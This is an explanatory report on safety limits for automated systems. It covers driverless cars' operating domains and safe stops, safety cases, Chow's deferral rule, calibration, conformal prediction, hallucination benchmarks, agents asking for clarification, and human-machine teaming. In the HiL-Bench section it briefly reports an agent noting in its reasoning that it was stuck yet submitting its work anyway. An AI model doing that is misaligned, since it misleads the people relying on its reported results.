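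A single limit for all situations is often too crude. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports how much noise in the sensor data a driving model could tolerate in six kinds of traffic scenario. One overall limit was stricter than necessary for four of them. The paper also notes that two kinds of noise can cause the same average error while one causes many more severe failures, so a limit based on averages can miss the more dangerous kind.

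Limits can also depend on speed, because a car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second per second needs about 65 metres to stop from 90 km/h (25 metres per second). If fog cuts detection to 40 metres, the car has to slow to about 69 km/h. If the road is also wet and braking falls to 4 metres per second per second, the limit is 58 km/h. The car can therefore often slow down instead of stopping, though this creates a risk if the drivers behind do not slow down too.

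A car can check its location against a map and the time against a clock. Measuring visibility is harder, because a camera image of thick fog can look much like one of an empty road under a grey sky. The car can test its sensors on objects known to be there. If the map shows a large building 100 metres ahead and the lidar gets no reflection from it, the lidar's range has probably fallen. If radar detects a car at 80 metres that is absent from the camera image, visibility is probably below 80 metres. A camera-only car can't make this second check and has to estimate visibility from the image itself.

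Even a perfect check may come too late, because a car at 90 km/h covers 50 metres in two seconds and can be deep in a fog bank before it has slowed down. Weather forecasts and reports from other cars can give earlier warning, and a company can use them to keep its cars out of risky areas altogether, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads.

### When stopping is unsafe

A car that leaves its operating limits or develops a serious fault has to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a standstill. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 possible reasons for such a manoeuvre, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who interfere with the driving. Under guidance proposed for UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manoeuvre might end in the lane, on the hard shoulder, off the motorway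 or in the nearest parking space.

"Minimal risk" means the lowest risk available at the time, which can still be high. If a car stops in its lane because of fog, the fog also hides it from a lorry behind. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, or be left on a railway crossing or in rising water. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre performed without assessing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

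The best place to stop depends partly on how long the car will be there:

total risk = risk of getting there + (risk per minute × minutes spent there)

Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, plus 10 in 100,000 for each minute the car stands there. Reaching the shoulder carries a 5 in 100,000 chance because the car has to change lanes, but waiting there adds only 1 in 100,000 per minute. For a 20-minute wait, the total risk is 201 in 100,000 in the lane and 25 in 100,000 on the shoulder. For a 15-second pause while a sensor restarts, staying in the lane is slightly safer.

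The car also needs enough working equipment to reach a better stopping place. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* proposes a hierarchy of stops for this reason. A car that has lost one of two power supplies might still drive to a depot, while one that has lost all its cameras might have to stop where it is.

Moving out of traffic can be more dangerous than staying put, although it is sensible after most minor collisions. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to detect that she was underneath the car, so the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic and dragged her about six metres.

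Under EU law, a fully automated car that has made a safe stop may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin find that neither the rules nor the main standards specify in detail how the car should rejoin traffic, or what to do with one that is only partly working. They conclude that outside help will be essential at least while such cars are being introduced.

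### Hazards in a system that works as designed

The Cruise taxi could have made its mistake with every part working. Carmakers have long used a standard called ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions, such as a camera whose chip fails. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers risks that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera points into the sun. ISO (2022) defines the standard's subject as unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do. These cause harm only when something in the surroundings, called a triggering condition, exposes them. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway.

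The method sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car copes, and engineers have evidence that it does | Engineers know about the problem and have to deal with it |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has examined the scenario | Nobody knows about the problem yet |

Engineers first identify harmful things the car might do and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then search for weaknesses in the car and the conditions that trigger them. If they discover that low sun hides a school bus's lights, that scenario moves from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous. They can improve the car, restrict its use or hand control to a person, then test whether the scenario is now safe. A fix can create new problems, so they repeat the analysis after each change.

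To find unknown hazards, engineers drive on real roads and generate large numbers of simulated scenarios by varying factors such as speed, lighting and the positions of other vehicles. Simulation can find unexpected combinations, but only of elements that somebody thought to include, so a simulator without police officers cannot reveal that a car ignores an officer's raised hand.

### The safety case

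A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim, such as that a car is acceptably safe on certain roads by day, into smaller claims about sensors, software and safe stopping, each backed by evidence such as test results. Operating limits make the task manageable by reducing the evidence needed. For example, a car that never drives in snow needs evidence that it will stay out of snow, but not evidence about how it handles snow.

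Safety cases are central to the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Carmakers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), that it drives at least as well as a competent person. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in use.

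The hardest claim to support is that few unknown hazards remain. One approach is to drive a long way and count harmful events. If such events occur at random at a constant rate, a developer who has seen none can be 95% confident that the rate is below a given limit after driving:

distance needed = 3 / highest acceptable rate

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, close to the American average, this means 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet had not driven that far without a human driver by June 2026, and strictly speaking the count restarts whenever an update changes how the cars drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce the amount of driving and found that all had significant shortcomings and none could fully replace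 road tests.

Engineers can also estimate how often new kinds of problem will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If engineers have logged 2,000 near misses, and 60 were each the only one of their kind, there is about a 3% chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind. The estimate covers only near misses that somebody noticed, so it leaves out cases such as a car passing close to a cyclist without detecting her.

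A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006, a year after engineers completed a safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who set out to show that a machine is safe may not look hard for evidence that it is dangerous.

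Monitoring vehicles in use can correct a safety case if companies report the right events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, pointed out a gap in the draft UN rules in April 2026. Companies would have to report a car that failed to reach a minimal risk condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it by stopping in an unsafe place.

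## Machines that pass doubtful cases to a person

A machine defers when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it itself. A program that reads mammograms can send a difficult one to a radiologist and carry on with the next, and a driverless car that has stopped in fog may need a person to decide when it can set off again. Deferral can keep most of the savings of automation while avoiding many of the errors, but only if the machine passes on the right cases. That is fairly easy when it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, but a machine that has misread a picture often can't make that estimate.

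### Chow's rule

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to name one. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states his rule as a theorem: the machine should reject a case when its expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. If a person takes the rejected cases, that cost includes the person's time and the person's own mistakes. The machine should therefore defer when:

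machine's chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review + person's chance of error × cost of an error

If an error costs $100, a review costs $1 and the person reviewing is wrong 2% of the time, deferring costs $3 on average: $1 for the review and $2 for the person's errors. The machine should therefore defer when its own chance of error is above 3%. If an error costs only $10, deferring costs $1.20 and the threshold rises to 12%.

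The machine only needs to determine whether its chance of error is above or below the threshold, not the exact chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 20%. The machine should answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

Using the rule to decide which cases the machine answers is called selective prediction. The machine's coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its risk is its error rate on those cases. The table shows both for 10,000 invented cases, using the costs from the first example. The machine's chance of error is 0.1% in 6,000 of the cases, 1% in 2,000, 5% in 1,000, 20% in 700 and 40% in 300.

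| Highest chance of error the machine accepts | Coverage | Machine's errors | Risk | Total cost, including review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 6 | 0.1% | 12,600 |
| 1% | 80% | 26 | 0.3% | 8,600 |
| 5% | 90% | 76 | 0.8% | 10,600 |
| 20% | 97% | 216 | 2.2% | 22,500 |
| 40% | 100% | 336 | 3.4% | 33,600 |

The cost is lowest in the row where the machine decides the 1% cases and passes the 5% cases to a person, as the 3% threshold requires. Having a person decide every case would cost 30,000.

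Deferring the 300 worst cases prevents 120 machine errors, while deferring the 2,000 cases in the 1% group prevents only 20. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns, building on a paper Chow published in 1970. Designers who can't quantify the harm from errors can set an accuracy target instead. They rank the answers by confidence and keep as many of the top ones as the target allows, as *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) explains. With a target of at most 1% errors, the machine in the table could decide 90% of the cases.

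### Calibration

Chow's rule is optimal only if the machine's probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls such accuracy impossible in practice. A machine is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it is right in about 97% of the cases where it gives 97% confidence. An overconfident machine might give 99% confidence in cases where it is right 90% of the time. It would then decide those cases itself at an average cost of 10 each, instead of passing them to a person at a cost of 3.

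To measure calibration, engineers sort a machine's answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between confidence and accuracy)

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image-recognition networks of the time were badly overconfident. They corrected much of this by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using a separate set of labelled pictures. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer ranks highest.

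Deferral needs confidence that is well calibrated and also differs between easy and hard cases. The machine in the table is right 96.6% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a confidence of 96.6% for every case. But its stated chance of error would then always be 3.4%, just above the threshold, and it would defer all 10,000 cases.

Vision-language models have no single obvious measure of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares three: the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, and the agreement among its repeated answers. Agreement would be a poor guide for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose mistakes on Humanity's First Exam were mostly the same wrong answers repeated.

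### Learning which cases people get right

In the first example, the person had a 2% chance of error on every case. In practice, people find some cases much harder than others, and these are not always the cases that are hard for the machine. Suppose the machine has a 10% chance of error on each of two scans, while a radiologist has a 1% chance on the first and a 30% chance on the second. Deferring the first scan gives an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2, which is better than the machine's 10. Deferring the second gives 1 + 30 = 31, so the machine should decide that one itself, even though its chance of error is the same on both.

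Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a system to tell such cases apart. The training data include the correct answer and the person's answer for each case. The system learns both to answer and to choose who answers, with the aim of making the average of this cost as low as possible:

- if the machine decides: cost of an error if the machine is wrong, otherwise 0
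- if it defers: cost of review, plus cost of an error if the person is wrong

Passing cases to a person can also improve the machine's own answers. If radiologists nearly always get a certain kind of scan right, the network can use more of its limited capacity on the others.

The system can't learn directly from this loss, because networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually changes no decisions and so leaves the loss the same. Engineers instead use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which changes a little with every adjustment. The method in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats each available expert as one more possible answer, so a system that sorts pictures into ten categories and can call on three experts has 13 options.

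A system can do well on the surrogate loss used to train it and still defer the wrong cases. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several earlier surrogate losses lacked a basic guarantee that minimising them leads to zero loss on the true objective when the kind of model being trained can achieve it. The paper provides such guarantees for systems with several experts. These results concern idealised training and don't show how well a system will work in a hospital.

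In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a medical system that learns from a diagnostic program's confidence scores and clinicians' past decisions when to rely on the program. On past British breast-screening data, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than the standard procedure with two readers, without missing more cancers. But the clinicians had made their decisions before the system existed, and they might decide differently if they saw only the cases it sent them. A hospital that hires new radiologists may also need new data, because the system has learned the strengths of their predecessors.

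### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A standard image classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the categories it has learned. If it was trained only on cats and dogs and is shown a teapot, it must split its confidence between cat and dog, and it may give one of them nearly all of it. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but a leading network assigned them to familiar categories with more than 99% confidence.

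Engineers therefore try to recognise unfamiliar inputs separately. One method compares the network's internal description of a new picture with its descriptions of the training pictures, and passes the picture to a person if its description is far from all the others. Another trains several networks from different random starting points and passes the picture to a person when their answers differ, since their answers are less likely to match on things absent from the training data.

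A third method trains a model to estimate how probable each picture is, and treats improbable ones as unfamiliar. This method can fail badly. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. House numbers are plainer, and simple pictures can get high probabilities even when they are unlike anything in the model's training data.

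Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. A warehouse program may count pallets correctly the first time it sees them in blue film, so sending every unfamiliar picture to a person would waste time. A model can also fail on a familiar kind of picture. On Humanity's First Exam, leading models missed just one of four similar questions, and a detector of unfamiliar pictures would probably not have flagged that one.

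### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, gives a guarantee without requiring calibrated probabilities. The program answers with a list of possible labels, long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. They collect 999 labelled pictures that the program did not see in training.
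2. They give each picture a score of 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the correct label. A high score means the correct label looked unlikely.
3. They sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as a cut-off.
4. For a new picture, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and if it is, the list includes the correct label. This holds even for a bad program, though its lists will be long. The machine can act when the list has one label and pass the case to a person when it has several.

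The guarantee is an average over all pictures, so the lists with a single label, on which the machine acts, may be right less than 90% of the time. It also doesn't apply separately to each kind of picture. If 95% of the pictures are clear and 5% are foggy, the lists could include the right label for 94% of the clear ones but only 14% of the foggy ones and still meet the guaranteed 90% overall.

If half of the pictures in December are foggy, the rate falls to 54%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new pictures come from a different mix than the 999, a problem called distribution shift. Engineers can partly correct for it. If they know how the mix has changed, they can give foggy pictures more weight when they choose the cut-off. If they soon learn the right answers, they can keep adjusting the cut-off as mistakes come in. Usually, neither can be done in time for a car entering a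 fog bank.

### Confident mistakes

Deferring to a person could have helped the Waymo car that drove into floodwater, because its software had detected the danger and could have stopped the car and requested help. It would probably not have helped the cars that failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix, since a car may not request help with a sign it has not recognised.

A few errors like the missed signs can cancel most of the benefit of deferral. Suppose 200 of the 6,000 cases in which the table's machine has the highest confidence are foggy pictures that it misreads with complete confidence. The total cost at the best threshold rises from 8,600 to about 28,600, nearly as much as having a person decide everything. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the machine's confidence is as high for the foggy pictures as for the easy ones.

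*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples from three openly available vision-language models. The models answered that visible objects were absent, or got colours wrong, with confidence above 99%. Their answers hardly changed when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture, although the vision encoder had picked up the evidence. The paper shows only six such pictures, chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't indicate how common it is in those models or in the best current ones.

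Other research suggests that a model's confidence is least useful when the evidence is poor. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a confidence threshold worked on familiar material, but that confidence fell too little when the evidence got worse. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that step-by-step reasoning makes vision-language models overconfident, which can worsen this problem. This is probably because a model that has written out an argument for an answer then assigns that answer a high probability, even if the argument began with a misreading.

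A better test of an answer is whether the picture supports it. *SIEVES* (2026) scores the visual evidence for each answer and defers when that evidence is weak. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* proposes measuring how much an answer depends on the relevant part of the picture. It finds that this measure is not always the best signal and recommends combining it with others. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* checks answers with a separate object detector, which adds about 87 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 950 for asking the model five times. The detector may still share some of the first model's mistakes.

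Engineers can also have a person check a random sample of the confident answers. In the example with 200 foggy pictures, about 3.4% of the confident answers are wrong, so someone who correctly checks 100 of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. That would reveal the problem, but most of the other misread pictures would still get through.

### How often models guess

Language models can defer simply by saying that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they do this with difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models have to answer from memory, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

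wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how a model responds when it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis describes this as a tendency to guess, but some of the wrong answers may come from false information in the model, with no sign that it was false.

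A model with a low rate isn't necessarily the most useful. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, Carbon 58% and Claude Fable 5.2 79%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Fable 5.2 has the highest at 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of those it didn't get right.

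The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. This scoring suits a quiz better than a hospital, where a wrong answer can do more harm than a right one does good. The table gives the cost per 100 questions if a person who errs 2% of the time takes the questions the model leaves, at a cost of 1 each. Partial answers count as unanswered.

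| Model | Right | Wrong | Left to a person | Cost if an error costs 100 | Cost if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 1,227 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 611 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 350 | 59 |

When errors are serious, the model with the least knowledge is the best of the three to use, because it leaves so many questions to the person. The ranking reverses when errors are minor.

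Guessing rates have changed quickly, sometimes for the worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on an earlier version of the test fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer questions to guess at.

The choice of test matters even more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. These figures can't be compared with the 51%, which covers only questions the model failed on a test designed to be hard. A model that can search the web would also have less need to guess.

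### When agents stop to ask

An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may not discover what it needs to ask until it is halfway through. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person for help, but the person answered only questions about these gaps. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within three tries.

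| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The scores are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but an agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps will resolve all four only about 14% of the time. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and proceeded on wrong assumptions, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

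An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also scored how many of its questions were relevant. They then trained a smaller model, rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model found more of the gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also helped with the other, so the model had learned something more general than what to ask about one kind of task.

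These models are from early 2026, and the researchers chose tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without asking. But newer research has found a similar weakness. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. One driver might have to be back by 10:00, for example. They measured how much each fact mattered by its regret:

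regret = the smallest worst-case loss of any plan made without knowing whether the fact is true

If the same plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking, however unsure it is. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe unchanged, so the agent didn't need to ask about it.

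The models found out 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, only slightly better than asking at random. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The test made asking harder than it often is in real life, because the operator would not answer general questions such as "any other constraints?". But after a wrong plan, 43% of real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated operator's replies.

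Agents stop to ask questions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about half a million sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the data can't show how often it failed to ask when it should have.

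Chow's rule treats the burden of a review as fixed, but it rises when several agents depend on one person. If each question takes two minutes to answer and each agent asks one an hour, 20 agents keep the person busy for 40 minutes of every hour. With more than 30, questions arrive faster than the person can answer them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out what agents should do when they can either search for a missing fact or ask a busy person. An agent with other work to do can have reason to ask sooner, probably because it loses less by waiting. But asking sooner puts more demand on the person, who may have other agents waiting.

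## When a person and a machine together do better than either

In many jobs, a person and a machine work on the same case, rather than the machine deferring the whole case to the person. For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram on which a program has already marked suspicious spots. Researchers call it complementarity when the pair does better than either would alone. In experiments up to 2023, a machine's help usually improved people's results, but the machine alone often did better than the pair. Newer experiments with stronger models have had mixed results.

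### Ten levels and four functions

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, lists a later version of them:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
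| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If the person does nothing, perhaps because they have left the room, a computer at level 5 waits, while one at level 6 goes ahead.

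A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers who use the model first consider how each choice of level would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, readiness to question the machine, and skills. They then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

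The table applies the four functions to breast screening. It compares the procedure in the Swedish trial with an invented one in which the program clears low-risk women by itself.

| Function | Swedish trial | More automated design |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A person positions the woman and an X-ray machine takes the picture | The same |
| Analysing it | The program scores the risk and marks suspicious spots, and radiologists study every picture | Radiologists study only the higher-risk pictures |
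| Deciding | The program decides whether one or two radiologists read the picture, and they decide whether to call the woman back | The program clears low-risk women, and radiologists decide about the rest |
| Acting | Staff contact the woman | Software sends the all-clear letters, and staff contact the rest |

Even in the trial, the program decided on its own how many radiologists would look at each picture, but it only advised on the decision that mattered most to the woman. Describing the whole system as "level 4" would hide this difference.

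The more automated design would reduce radiologists' workload. Cancer would also appear in a larger share of the images they read, which might help, since people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. But if the program gave a woman with cancer a low score, nobody would look at her images.

### Matching the work to the person or the machine

Cummings, an engineer, starts from the kind of thinking a task requires. She takes three kinds (skills, rules and knowledge) from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and adds a fourth, expertise.

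| Kind of work | Example in flying | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills: practised, nearly automatic corrections | Holding a steady height and speed | A machine, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rules: choosing and following a procedure | Working through the checklist for an engine warning | Possibly a machine, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge: making a plan from an understanding of the situation | Choosing where to land without engines | A person, while a machine organises and filters the data |
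| Expertise: judgement gained by coping with many different conditions | Handling a failure unlike any in training | A person, with a machine's help |

In January 2009 an airliner lost thrust in both engines after taking off from New York, and the captain decided to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport. Cummings explains that the aircraft's computers meanwhile calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted the plane's pitch, which pilots find hard to do steadily by hand.

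Uncertainty affects whether a person or a machine should do a task. A machine is well suited to holding a steady speed until its speed sensor fails. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice made the speed readings wrong. The crew suddenly had to fly the plane in conditions they had not learned to handle, and it crashed.

Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were beyond computers for the time being. This part of her scheme is out of date, since AI systems now forecast world events about as well as expert forecasters, while driverless cars still misread rows of cones. Her emphasis on uncertainty has held up better. Her example was a traffic officer's gestures, which look simple but are very hard for a driverless car to interpret, and in November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over officers' hand signals.

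### Automation changes the person's job

Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that designers should stop comparing people with machines. De Winter and Dodou quote him as accepting that the facts in every version of the Fitts list were correct. But he objected that designers can compare the two only by describing the person's work in a machine's terms, such as speed and precision. Engineers can generally build a machine that does better on those terms, so the comparison favours removing the person. Jordan wanted designs that combined people's flexibility with machines' consistency.

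De Winter and Dodou reply that the human abilities on the 1951 list, such as inductive reasoning, were ones that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. Machine learning has weakened this reply because engineers no longer need such a description.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that when a machine takes over part of a job, it transforms what people do in the rest and forces them to adapt their skills. They say designers should therefore ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

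*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) cites an example from heart surgery. Hospitals had introduced new equipment to monitor patients on heart-lung machines, but its standard display did not let anaesthetic teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure. So before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero and assign the channels to a different window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. A table of who does what would show the machine measuring blood pressure and the team watching it, but would leave out the work of making the display usable.

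Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems work only because people vary what they do to fill the gaps that designers left. That is convincing for an operating theatre, where the equipment did not fit the task, but less so for repeated predictions, such as who will break parole, where consistency helps.

Other critics want designers to plan for interdependence, in which each side's work depends on what the other is doing. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical colleague who does every task well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone. That colleague would be a nuisance in a fast-moving team, and so would a machine with the same limitation. Bradshaw and his colleagues want people to be able to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it.

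The Boeing 737 MAX lacked coordination between pilots and software. Hollnagel and Dekker describe how Boeing added software to make the plane handle like earlier models but did not tell pilots about it. When the software pushed the nose down on two flights, the crews did not know why, and both planes crashed. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, so engineers should improve capability and coordination together.

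Bradshaw and colleagues also object to levels of automation, because a mission consists of many functions that run at the same time and change hands as it goes on. They support a 2012 recommendation by a US Defense Science Board task force that the military stop debating definitions of levels. Cummings similarly said, in a talk reported by the National Academies, that engineering students who hear there is a level five will design a system to be level five. Setting levels by function, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, answers part of this criticism. But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that even such models may not describe how operators behave in complex workplaces.

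### The case for the Fitts list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which tasks designers automate, not as a set of instructions. They judge it by six standards, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it fits the facts. They argue that in most systems, computers collect data and make routine adjustments while people diagnose problems and plan, roughly as the list predicts. More detailed models often cover only one kind of system, and researchers have tested many only in laboratories.

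They also point out that engineers cannot use theories of teamwork to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are so general that evidence can hardly refute them. This is a fair criticism of Dekker and Woods. A hospital that buys a monitor still has to decide whether software or a nurse will sound the alarm when blood pressure falls, and advice to make the two work well together does not answer that question.

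The way designers usually divide work between people and machines may not be the best way. For example, giving each function to whichever does it better overlooks cases in which the weaker of the two can still improve the result.

### How a weaker partner can help

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 90 right and the machine 95, and there are two questions that both get wrong.

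| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 87 | 3 |
| **Person wrong** | 8 | 2 |

They disagree on 11 questions, and one of them must be right each time. The pair's accuracy depends on how often it settles these disagreements correctly:

accuracy of the pair = 87% + (11% × share of disagreements settled correctly)

The machine is right in 8 of the 11 disagreements, so the pair has to choose correctly in more than 8 (about 73%) to beat the machine's 95%. Choosing by coin toss would give 92.5% on average, which is better than the person but worse than the machine. Choosing correctly every time would give 98%.

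A person and a machine can do better together than the machine alone even if the person misjudges some of their disagreements. Suppose she follows the machine except in three cases where she feels sure it is wrong, and she is right in two of them. She corrects two errors and introduces one, so the pair gets 96 right, one more than the machine.

The amount to gain depends on how much their errors overlap:

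| Questions both get wrong | Disagreements | Share they must settle correctly to beat the machine | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | more than 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 11 | more than 73% | 98% |
| 4 | 7 | more than 86% | 96% |
| 5 | 5 | impossible | 95% |

In the last row, the person is also wrong on all five cases the machine gets wrong, so she can't correct any of them. A less accurate person whose mistakes differ from the machine's can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes.

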